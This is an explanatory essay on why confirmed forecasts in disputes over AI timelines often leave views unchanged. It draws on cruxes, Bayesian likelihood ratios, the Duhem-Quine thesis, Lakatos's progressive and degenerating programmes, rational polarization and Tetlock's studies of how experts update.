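# Why correct forecasts often fail to change minds: cruxes, fallback positions and moved goalposts in disputes over AI timelines

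## What makes a forecast a crux, and how can a correct one fail to be?

Around the start of 2025, the median participant in a public survey forecast that by the end of that year the best AI system would score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 40.7%. But Epoch AI reported in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that participants who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the survey's benchmark questions as those who expected this later. The results therefore gave neither group much reason to change its timeline.

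The survey is part of a wider dispute over AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach given levels of ability, especially that of human experts. These forecasts can differ by decades. Nobody in the dispute wants to wait that long to learn who was right, so they look for evidence in nearer events, such as a test score, a company's revenue or a mathematical proof. A nearer event can favor one view over another only if the views gave it different probabilities beforehand, and quite often they did not.

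### Forecasts, resolution and cruxes

A forecast is a claim about the future with a number attached, usually a probability. Words alone are too vague. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA discovered that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report had anything from 20% to 80% in mind. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's handbook chapter on handling disagreement, includes the story.

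A forecasting question resolves to yes, no or a number at a stated date, according to stated criteria. The survey's mathematics question also ran on the forecasting platform Metaculus, under the title *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* That wording specifies a quantity and a date, but not whose measurement counts. The score of roughly 25% that forecasters started from came from OpenAI's internal tests of its o3 model. Epoch AI, whose own tests decided the outcome, had never measured o3 above about 18.7%. Forecasting researchers call the work of settling such details operationalization. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models), which nobody can resolve until someone writes down what counts as major.

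The main question in a dispute is the larger and usually distant one, such as when AI will outperform the best human researchers. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would substantially change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a crux for both parties. The technique of looking for one comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills in workshops. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) is a public account of it.

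The original version is strict. Two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about. The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B was false, and the person who denies A would accept it on learning that B was true. In Sabien's example, A is that pupils should wear school uniforms, and B might be that uniforms blur class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. Ideally, B is easier to check than A. If it isn't, the pair look for a C that bears on B in the same way. Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone has checked it, because the two people now agree that the truth of B would settle their dispute about A, and they can look at the evidence together.

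Beliefs rarely rest on a single reason, and Sabien allows for this. A person may have something like eight "co-cruxes", of which any five are enough to support the conclusion. They can lose three and still have no reason to give it up, which will frustrate an opponent who has just won all three arguments. The handbook chapter therefore sets a weaker requirement than the essay did: B need only have the potential to change either person's mind about A. It acknowledges that after two people settle B, one of them may find that their view of A has not changed. As a precaution, before treating B as a crux, both people imagine it settled each way and look for any hesitation about the conclusion that is supposed to follow. This is teaching practice more than science, and the chapter describes the technique as not yet formally studied.

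Forecasters use "crux" a little differently. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models think up useful questions, defines a crux as a smaller question whose answer should shift belief about a larger one. If the larger question is whether the United States will enter a recession within two years, "Will investment in AI data centers plateau or contract in the next six months?" is a decent crux. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is related to the topic but too vague to resolve. This definition doesn't involve a second person, so a question can be a crux for one party to a dispute and not for the other. It takes some arithmetic to see when the answer will affect their disagreement.

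### What a resolved forecast is worth

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability. Let F be the view that AI progress is fast and S the view that it is slow, and suppose for simplicity that exactly one of them is right. Let E be some event that either view might have led people to expect. In its odds form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

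or, written out,

P(F | E) / P(S | E) = (P(F) / P(S)) × (P(E | F) / P(E | S))

Odds are a ratio of probabilities, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds are the odds of F against S before the event, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the event's probability given F divided by its probability given S. The formula follows from the more familiar version of the rule, P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the same equation for S cancels P(E). The change in the odds therefore depends only on the likelihood ratio, not on how surprising the event was overall.

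Now take someone who is undecided, at even odds between F and S, and two questions. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Question | Probability on F | Probability on S | Belief in F after a yes | Belief in F after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates a named benchmark by 2027 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51.4% | 40% |
| AI doubles one laboratory's research speed by 2027 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% | 36% |

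Saturating a benchmark means matching or beating human experts across its tasks. A yes on the first question has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.06 to 1, and belief in F rises from 50% to 51.4%. A yes on the second question has a ratio of 0.50 / 0.10 = 5, so the odds become 5 to 1 and belief in F rises to 83%. A no on the second question has a ratio of 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56, which lowers belief in F to 36%. The second is a discriminating question, meaning one to which rival views give clearly different probabilities, so either answer shifts belief in F.

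A no on the first question would lower F to 40%, but the undecided person gives a no only a 12.5% chance. A yes would raise F only slightly, because a correct forecast can't change an opponent's mind much when the opponent also thought the result likely. Even if believers in fast progress had been completely certain of the benchmark result, the ratio would be 1 / 0.85, and F would rise only to 54%.

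The near-agreement in the first row is invented but plausible. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) brought together people who expect AI to bring rapid, radical change and people who expect gradual change, like the change electricity brought. Both camps expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years. Both also thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, leading models at the time.

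Many weak results could in principle add up to a strong one. Ten successes with a ratio of 1.06 each would give a combined ratio of about 1.8 and bring F to 64%, and about 28 would equal a single yes on research speed. But the ratios can be multiplied only if the successes are independent of one another once we assume F or S, and benchmark scores mostly are not. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because one underlying capability drives them all. Ten such successes may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than the first two or three.

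People in a real dispute also do not start at even odds. Suppose one person puts 90% on F, another puts 10% on it, and both accept the probabilities in the table. A yes on the benchmark moves them to 90.5% and 10.5%, so the gap between them stays at 80 points. A yes on research speed moves them to 98% and 36%, which narrows the gap to 62 points. The doubter has changed their mind a lot, but the two still disagree. So even a good question that resolves cleanly and gets an honest response from everybody can leave most of the disagreement in place.

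### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is how close a forecast came to what happened, and discrimination is how far the rival views differed about it beforehand. A forecast can have one without the other. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. In the same example, if AI saturates the benchmark, the believer in F, who said 0.90, scores 0.01, and the believer in S, who said 0.85, scores about 0.02, both excellent scores. On research speed, the believer in F said 0.50 and will score 0.25 whatever happens, as any 50% forecast does. The believer in S will score 0.01 if the answer is no and 0.81 if it is yes. Someone who wanted a good track record would answer questions like the first, which test nothing in dispute.

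Something like this happened in the 2025 survey. On the benchmark questions, the group that expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and the group that expected it later had +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Still, people with short timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, including on FrontierMath. Half of the respondents expected such machines by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so hardly anyone with very long timelines took part. The similar mean scores are evidence that this survey did not separate its two groups, but only weak evidence for any broader conclusion.

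Benchmark forecasts also need not follow timelines. Someone may expect human-level AI to come late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards it. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. The belief that benchmark scores track real ability is an auxiliary assumption, meaning that a person can give it up while keeping the view it supported.

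A forecast can also be wrong without helping to decide between rival views. The median participant expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion, even though the participants were unusually bullish about AI. This result favours fast timelines only if the people who held them had thought a figure like $30 billion more likely than their opponents had.

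An event's fame also doesn't determine its likelihood ratio. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, found with the company's AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published in Understanding AI, offers two readings. The proof may be a sign that superintelligence is close, or the skill involved may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding. Someone who believes in slow progress but already expected AI to conquer mathematics has little reason to become less confident in that belief, whereas someone who held it partly because they thought such a proof was decades away should become much less confident.

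McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, observe that most earlier forecasting research concentrated on finding accurate forecasters and making forecasts more accurate, and put comparatively little effort into choosing what to forecast. They interviewed experts about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the responses into forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their own views. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Eight judges are few, and questions are often popular because people care about the answer for its own sake. Still, a ninefold difference suggests that a question's popularity is a poor guide to its value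 as evidence.

The same institute had already seen in a 2022 tournament that a forecast can be accurate without distinguishing between the two sides of a dispute. AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) often agreed about short-term developments in AI but differed widely on the chance of extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that progress in many AI capabilities, a common topic of public argument, did not seem to be a strong crux. Its main question was about catastrophe, not timelines, so the finding applies to timeline disputes only by analogy.

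A high likelihood ratio is not enough to make a question useful, either. Dai and colleagues repeat a warning from the institute's work that such ratios ignore how likely the event is. Suppose F gives some event a 1% chance and S gives it one in ten thousand. A yes would have a ratio of 100 and would nearly settle the argument. But the answer will almost certainly be no, which lowers an undecided person's confidence in F only from 50% to 49.8%. Value of information accounts for this by measuring how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the main question.

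Even when a question resolves against someone, the result doesn't determine which position they take next. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models a position as an assignment of true or false to every proposition under discussion. When an argument makes a debater's position untenable, they move to another one, their fallback position. Moving the goalposts, by contrast, means changing the test for a claim after AI has met or failed the original test.

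## Why can a confirmed prediction leave a reasonable person's view unchanged?

When an opponent's forecast comes true, people sometimes keep their view out of stubbornness, but a person can also reason correctly and still change their mind little or not at all, for any of four reasons. Both views may have predicted the event. The person may have expected the event already. The event may bear on a belief that their conclusion doesn't depend on. Or it may show that they were wrong about something, but the mistake is most likely in an auxiliary assumption rather than in the view itself.

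### Events with little to teach

Both views predicted that the benchmark would be saturated, so the likelihood ratio was only 1.06. Imre Lakatos (1978) points out in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* that a falling stone is no success for Newton's theory of gravitation, however often the test is repeated, since every side already expected the stone to fall.

An event that a person already expected can't change their view much. The probability that a view h is true and an event d happens can't exceed the probability of h alone, so P(h | d) is at most P(h) / P(d). The same limit applies to the probability that h is false. Take someone who is 80% confident in a view and 95% sure that AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. If AI wins, their confidence can't rise above 0.80 / 0.95, or 84%, or fall below 1 −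 0.20 / 0.95, or 79%. They did most of their learning earlier, when they saw the results that made them so sure of the medal. Anyone can say afterwards that they expected it, so this defence is much stronger from someone who wrote down the 95% beforehand.

People also hold beliefs that their conclusions don't depend on. Suppose someone expects AI to change the economy slowly because firms take decades to reorganize around a new technology, and also thinks that AI is bad at mathematics. The medal refutes the belief about mathematics but doesn't affect the argument about firms. Sabien's precaution of imagining a crux settled each way would have shown in advance that the forecast didn't depend on AI's mathematical ability.

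### Testing beliefs in bundles

In these three cases, the event didn't count against the person's view. Cases are harder to judge when the event contradicts one of the person's beliefs and they have to work out which one.

A general theory rarely predicts anything observable by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not tell an astronomer what tonight's sky will look like, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imre Lakatos* explains. The astronomer also needs the positions, masses and velocities of the planets, including the Earth. These are auxiliary assumptions. If h is the theory, a the auxiliaries and O the predicted observation, a failed prediction has this logical form:

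If h and a are both true, then O. But not O. Therefore h and a are not both true.

Logic shows only that at least one of the two is false, not which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, in a passage that the psychologist Samuel Gershman quotes in *How to never be wrong* (2018): "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

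In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) extended Duhem's claim from physics to all beliefs, including those about history, geography and even logic. One of the two dogmas is reductionism, the idea that each meaningful statement is equivalent to one built from terms for immediate experience. If that were true, we could test each belief separately. Quine argued that we instead test beliefs together, and have a lot of freedom in choosing which to revise after a surprise. The combined idea is called the Duhem–Quine thesis. Philosophers still dispute its more radical consequences, such as that evidence can never decide between theories, but Duhem's modest version is enough for disputes about AI.

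Astronomers have blamed auxiliary assumptions for failed predictions both rightly and wrongly. Uranus did not move quite as Newton's theory implied. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently calculated that the pull of an unknown planet would account for the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. The mistake had been to assume that no other large body was affecting the orbit. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but there was no such planet. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without an extra planet. Le Verrier reasoned the same way in both cases, and only later observations and a better theory showed that he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

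Lakatos thought scientists were right to protect their central theories from failed predictions. He proposed judging whole research programmes, each a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. A "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, scientists adjust the belt and keep the core. A Newtonian who finds a planet out of place checks the assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, then hundreds of other assumptions, and may eventually propose an unknown planet to explain the discrepancy. Lakatos argued that a policy of dropping every contradicted theory would have been ruinous. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone in the field knew that it could not properly explain the Moon's motion.

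Like Newton's laws, the statement "current methods will not reach general intelligence" yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions. It implies nothing about medals, for example, until someone adds an assumption about what winning them requires. Lakatos's policy lets someone who believes this core claim drop the added assumption, but it doesn't settle how confident they should remain in the claim.

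### How to share the blame

Gershman's answer comes from probability theory and builds on earlier work by philosophers, including Michael Strevens. A person has some degree of belief in each combination of core and auxiliary hypotheses. After a surprise, they update the probability of every combination by Bayes' rule and add up the probabilities of those that contain the core. The same rule applies to core and auxiliary hypotheses. The core usually survives because the person started with better evidence for it than for the auxiliary.

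Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone holds a core belief h, that current methods will not reach general intelligence, with a prior of 0.8. They also hold an auxiliary belief a, that olympiad mathematics needs general intelligence, with a prior of 0.6, and the two are independent. Then AI wins a gold medal, as it did in 2025. The probability of this was 0.05 if h and a are both true, and 0.6 otherwise.

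| Combination | Prior | Probability of a gold medal | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| h but not a | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.192 | 0.571 |
| a but not h | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.072 | 0.214 |
| neither | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.143 |

The products add up to 0.336, the overall probability this person assigned to the medal. Dividing each product by 0.336 gives the last column. Adding the two rows of that column that contain h shows that belief in the core falls from 0.80 to 0.64, and adding the two that contain a shows that belief in the auxiliary falls from 0.60 to 0.29.

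The sceptic's natural reply to the medal is that olympiad mathematics didn't need general intelligence after all. With these numbers, that reply is now the best bet, because the probability of h without a has risen from 32% to 57%. But a sceptic who adds that nothing has changed is mistaken, because their confidence in the core should have fallen by 16 percentage points.

The split depends on how much the person doubted each belief beforehand. In this example, with d for the medal, the two falls are

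P(h) − P(h | d) = k × (1 − P(h))

P(a) − P(a | d) = k × (1 − P(a))

where k is the same number in both lines, 0.55 × P(h) × P(a) / P(d). The person had a doubt of 0.2 about the core and 0.4 about the auxiliary, so the auxiliary falls twice as far. This neat rule needs the two beliefs to be independent beforehand, and it needs the medal to be equally likely in all the cases except the one where both are true. Keeping the core at 0.80 and changing only the prior of the auxiliary gives:

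| Prior of a | h after the medal | a after the medal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

A sceptic who was 90% sure that olympiad mathematics needs general intelligence should now think their core claim about current methods more likely false than true, while one who always doubted the connection can keep most of their confidence. They should react very differently to the same medal, even if they started with the same view of current methods. An outsider can't tell whether either reacted properly without knowing what they had thought about mathematics.

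Gershman works with a simpler case, which comes from Strevens. The event is impossible if h and a are both true and certain otherwise, which gives

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Here P(a | h) is the probability of the auxiliary for someone who accepts the core. With the olympiad priors, this formula lowers the probability of the core to 0.62 and, by symmetry, that of the auxiliary to 0.23. These are close to the figures above because 0.05 is close to zero.

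Both versions generously assume that once the person gives up a, the core fits the event as well as the rival view does. Gershman calls the strict form of this the consistency assumption and defends it as a feature of how people think, because they consider only a few alternative explanations and prefer ones that make the evidence nearly certain. But suppose that even if olympiad mathematics doesn't require general intelligence, current methods with no route to it would have had only a 0.3 probability of winning the medal. Then the core's probability falls to 0.50 instead of 0.64, because a sceptic who gives up the auxiliary still has to explain how such limited methods won.

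The calculation also can't show that the beliefs that go into it are sound. *How to never be wrong* covers conspiracy theories and religious belief as well as astronomy, and *When Rituals Fail* applies the same account to rainmaking. If a ritual brings no rain, its adherents may decide that someone in the community has broken a taboo, and if their prior belief in the ritual is strong enough, Bayes' rule supports that conclusion. Their mistake, if they made one, is in the prior. Gershman claims only that resistance to contrary evidence doesn't by itself prove people irrational, not that they really are this rational. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum thinks the evidence on how people change their beliefs points to a "psychological immune system" instead.

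### The cost of a rescue

A person who gives up an auxiliary can no longer use it to support the core. The belief that olympiad mathematics needs general intelligence made the medal count against the sceptic's core, but it also made AI's failures count in the core's favour. With the same numbers, a failure to win would have raised the sceptic's confidence in the core from 0.80 to 0.88. After the medal, a failure on a fresh set of olympiad problems would raise it only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the sceptic no longer thinks that such problems test for general intelligence. A sceptic who still cites AI's mistakes in olympiad mathematics as proof of its limits is relying on an assumption they gave up to save the core.

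The same holds on the other side. Someone who expects fast progress may predict that AI will transform office work by a certain year. If it doesn't, they may blame the assumption that firms adopt useful tools quickly. They may well be right, but then they can't treat the next impressive model as a sign that offices are about to change.

Repeated rescues should also lower confidence in the core. Suppose the sceptic separately assumes that olympiad mathematics, expert programming and scientific research each need general intelligence, and gives each of these auxiliaries a prior of 0.6. With the same probabilities of success as before, each AI success multiplies the odds on the core by 0.27 / 0.6 = 0.45. The core's probability falls from 0.80 to 0.64, then to 0.45, then to 0.27. Each rescue looks reasonable on its own, but someone who makes all three and still feels 80% confident has in effect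 gone back to their original prior each time.

As with the benchmark scores, the ratios multiply like this only if the successes are independent, and real ones probably aren't. A person who learns that olympiad mathematics doesn't need general intelligence may reasonably begin to doubt that programming does, and then AI's success at programming will surprise them less. In the extreme case, a second gold medal tests the same auxiliary again and lowers the probability of the core only from 0.64 to 0.62.

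### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Lakatos distinguished good rescues from bad ones without using probabilities. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict novel facts and some of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its new versions only explain facts others have already found, or if the new predictions keep failing. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Lakatos's example of degeneration is Marxism, whose followers explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution took place in backward Russia rather than in an industrial country.

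A novel prediction in this sense is one that rival programmes don't make, so Lakatos wanted something close to a high likelihood ratio. He later accepted Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can also count if nobody designed the core to explain it. Astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit for decades before Einstein, but he developed general relativity to solve other problems, so the theory deserves credit for getting the orbit right.

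Here is how the distinction might apply to three replies to the gold medal:

- A sceptic may say only that olympiad problems turned out not to need general intelligence. This predicts nothing new. It may be true, as the arithmetic above shows, but it earns the sceptic's programme no credit.
- A sceptic may say that AI won because olympiad problems have short solutions, and that it will not prove a famous open conjecture. This is a real prediction, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude refuted it.
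- A sceptic may say that AI will race ahead where a computer can check the answers and lag far behind where judging an answer takes people months. If a large and lasting gap appears, and believers in fast progress had not expected one, this rescue is progressive.

Lakatos distinguished three types of "ad hoc" rescue for a theory. The first adds no new content, and the second adds new content, none of which has come true. In the third, the new predictions do come true, but the programme's supporters reached them by patching instead of following its own plan of research. Gershman uses the term more loosely, for a hypothesis that had a low prior but fits the evidence well. By that standard, the hypothesis that Neptune existed was also ad hoc, though it turned out to be true.

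Lakatos set no limit on how long a programme may degenerate before its supporters should leave it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn objected that criteria are useless unless people can apply them at the time, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called standards without a time limit "verbal ornaments". Lakatos replied that judging a programme's record is different from telling people what to do about it. In his view, a scientist may stay with a degenerating programme in the hope of a comeback, so long as they admit how badly it has done: "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". But he thought journals should refuse to publish the scientist's work and foundations should refuse to fund it.

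Feyerabend posed a dilemma about this standard. If editors and funders enforce it, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. If nobody enforces it, it hardly differs from having no standard. Two cases support the worry about enforcement. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, but astronomers did not detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published. In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, Peter Urbach argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating. In 1987, James Flynn reported large gains in IQ between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Feyerabend's dilemma as unsolved.

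The missing time limit is less of a problem for some views about AI than for others. "AI will outperform the best human researchers by 2030" contains its own deadline. "Current methods will not reach general intelligence" doesn't, and its supporters could defend it for as long as people use anything resembling current methods. Gershman's approach sets no deadline either, but it gives the core a probability that can be tracked as it falls to 0.64, 0.45 and then 0.27, and each person can decide how low is too low to keep relying on the core. Lakatos would have rejected this, because he accepted Karl Popper's argument that every scientific theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence. That argument is a serious objection to assigning probabilities to universal laws of nature, but it carries less weight against people who already publish probabilities for their views.

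### Same evidence, opposite conclusions

Besides leaving views unchanged, a confirmed prediction can make both sides of a dispute more confident in their opposing views. Psychologists long treated this as irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it needn't be.

Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better. Neither has made a reasoning error. They draw opposite conclusions from the same position because they disagree about who is playing white.

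Jern and colleagues also modelled a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Afterwards, each side was more convinced of its original view. In the model, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and Bob is 20% confident. Each thinks it 80% likely that most experts disagree with them. Both believe that a study will reach the correct result 90% of the time if the experts are right, but that bias makes either result equally likely if the experts are wrong. Conflicting studies are therefore more likely if the experts are wrong, so Alice treats them as evidence that the death penalty deters crime and Bob treats them as evidence that it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, Alice's confidence that it deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls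 from 20% to about 12%.

Different starting opinions alone can't make two people move further apart on the same evidence. If they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction, as it did with the believer and the doubter in the research-speed example. They can move apart only if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing white or whether the experts are right. When Jern and colleagues filled such models with random probabilities, between about 5% and 12% of trials produced divergence. They add that the people in the 1979 experiment may not have been reasoning this way at all.

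A gold medal could divide people in the same way. Suppose one person thinks the winning system was a general-purpose model, and another thinks its makers trained it specially for mathematics because their general methods had stalled. The first will take the medal as a sign that general intelligence is near, and the second will take it as a sign that it isn't. More medals will only increase their disagreement. Finding out how the developers trained the system would help, just as Alice and Bob could ask who is playing white.

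Differences in background beliefs can justify only so much. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) argues that, under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must match their best estimate of what they will rationally think later. The olympiad example obeys this rule. The sceptic expected a medal with a probability of 0.336, which would take them to 0.64, and no medal with a probability of 0.664, which would take them to 0.88. The weighted average is 0.80, their opinion before the result. Someone who can tell in advance that either result will leave them more convinced is breaking the rule, whatever their background beliefs.

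Dorst nevertheless thinks that predictable polarization can be rational, and gives up the standard assumptions to allow for it. The exception covers ambiguous evidence, where the rational response isn't obvious. A medal is a clear enough result, but what it shows about general intelligence is not at all obvious, so people who argue about AI timelines could often claim the exception.

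## When is failing to update a fault in reasoning?

An outsider can judge such excuses only by knowing what the person believed before the event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock therefore asked political experts in advance for three probabilities: that their own view of, say, Soviet politics was right, that some event would happen if it was right, and that the event would happen if the main rival view was right instead. After the outcome, Tetlock asked again how confident they were in their view. By Bayes' rule, the first three answers determine what the fourth should be. An expert whose fourth answer differs has been inconsistent, whichever view is correct.

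### What experts did with their own numbers

These exercises were part of an almost 20-year study of 284 experts, which Tetlock described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock sorted them by thinking style, using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" combine many smaller ideas and doubt grand theories. When explaining their forecasts, hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", according to Cato Unbound.

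In a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte reports that when events went against their predictions, foxes made 59% of the shift that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs made only 19%. When events matched their predictions, foxes made 60% of the required shift and hedgehogs made 80%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

An invented example shows what those averages would mean. An expert is 80% confident in a view that gives a government an 80% chance of surviving the next election, and the rival view gives it 40%.

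| Confidence in the view afterwards | Government survives | Government falls |
|---|---|---|
| Required by Bayes' rule | 89% | 57% |
| Average fox | 85% | 67% |
| Average hedgehog | 87% | 76% |

Foxes update too little, but about equally so in both directions, while hedgehogs update far more readily after success than after failure. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a view, and gives the government an 80% chance of surviving the election if the view is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Before the election, the expert should give the government a 72% chance of surviving (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4). Weighting the two outcomes by those odds, a fox can expect to end up about 80% confident in the view, where they started, but a hedgehog can expect to end up at 84%. The hedgehog's updating breaks the rule that a person's present opinion should match their best estimate of their later one.

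The experts could have blamed an auxiliary assumption, as the sceptic did after the olympiad medal, only if their forecasts had not already allowed for it being false. On the sceptic's core view, the medal had a probability of 0.27. That is a weighted average of two probabilities, 0.05 if olympiad mathematics needs general intelligence and 0.60 if it doesn't, so it already includes the chance that the auxiliary is false. A sceptic who writes down 0.27, sees AI win and then stays at 80% because "the auxiliary was wrong" has counted the same doubt twice.

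A more serious objection is that the experts' first numbers may have been careless. Collins points out that they were filling in a survey with little at stake, probably often off the top of their heads. Hedgehogs also made bolder forecasts. Suppose the expert had given the government a 95% chance of surviving if their own view was right, and after it fell decided that 80% would have been wiser. Using 80%, they would make only 42% of the shift that their original numbers required. If the government had survived, the same correction would still have led them to make 85% of the required shift. Some of the hedgehogs' lopsided updating could therefore come from overconfident forecasts instead of a refusal to learn from the result. Overconfidence is still a fault, but it occurs before the result is known, and it can't explain experts who moved in the wrong direction.

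### Seven defences

Tetlock catalogued seven ways in which experts defended their views after a failed forecast. Hedgehogs used them more. The examples below are mostly invented.

| Defence | Example | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed, or asked the wrong question | "I said sanctions would work if every country joined, and some didn't." | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
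| An outside shock | "The economy would have grown in 2020 without the pandemic." | Both views made the shock equally likely, and it swamped their differences |
| It almost happened | "Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting to leave Canada in 1995." | The forecaster gives rivals the same credit for near misses |
| Wrong only on timing | "Canada will break up, just not yet." | The original forecast allowed for a late date |
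| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast revolutions." | The forecaster also lowers their confidence in their other forecasts |
| It was the right mistake | "It was safer to overestimate the enemy's arsenal." | It can justify a decision, but not the probability |
| Bad luck | "I said 80%, and this was the other 20%." | Other forecasts at 80% came true about 80% of the time |

Bayes' rule already allows for bad luck, which is why a single failure in the election example lowers confidence to 57% rather than to zero.

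Whether the timing defence works depends on how much chance the original forecast gave to a late event. Imagine two people who are each 50% confident that a country will break up, where the alternative is that it never will. The first thinks that a break-up, if it happens, is equally likely at any time in the next 30 years. The second thinks that a break-up, if it happens, has a 90% chance of coming within ten years. If the country is still intact after ten years, the first person's confidence should fall to 40% and the second's to 9%. Both can truthfully say that there is still time, but the second person's forecast left little chance of a later break-up.

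Collins reports that experts often called their own failed forecasts near misses, but almost none of them excused rivals on the same grounds. When Tetlock gave partial credit for near misses, it helped hedgehogs because they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large credits closed the gap with foxes.

Researchers can also check how much a near miss matters by rescoring the forecasts as if it had happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* for forecasts that had run for up to 25 years. Specialists had been no better than other forecasters at predicting border changes, and this remained true when the forecasts were rescored as if Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had won independence. Rescoring made a large difference for nuclear war. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons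 had thought war less likely than others did, and so had better Brier scores, 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had worse scores than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

### "I expected that anyway"

A person who misremembers their forecast may not need an excuse for having been wrong. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their answers. Within about two weeks, roughly two thirds of the students showed hindsight bias, remembering higher probabilities than they had given to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did.

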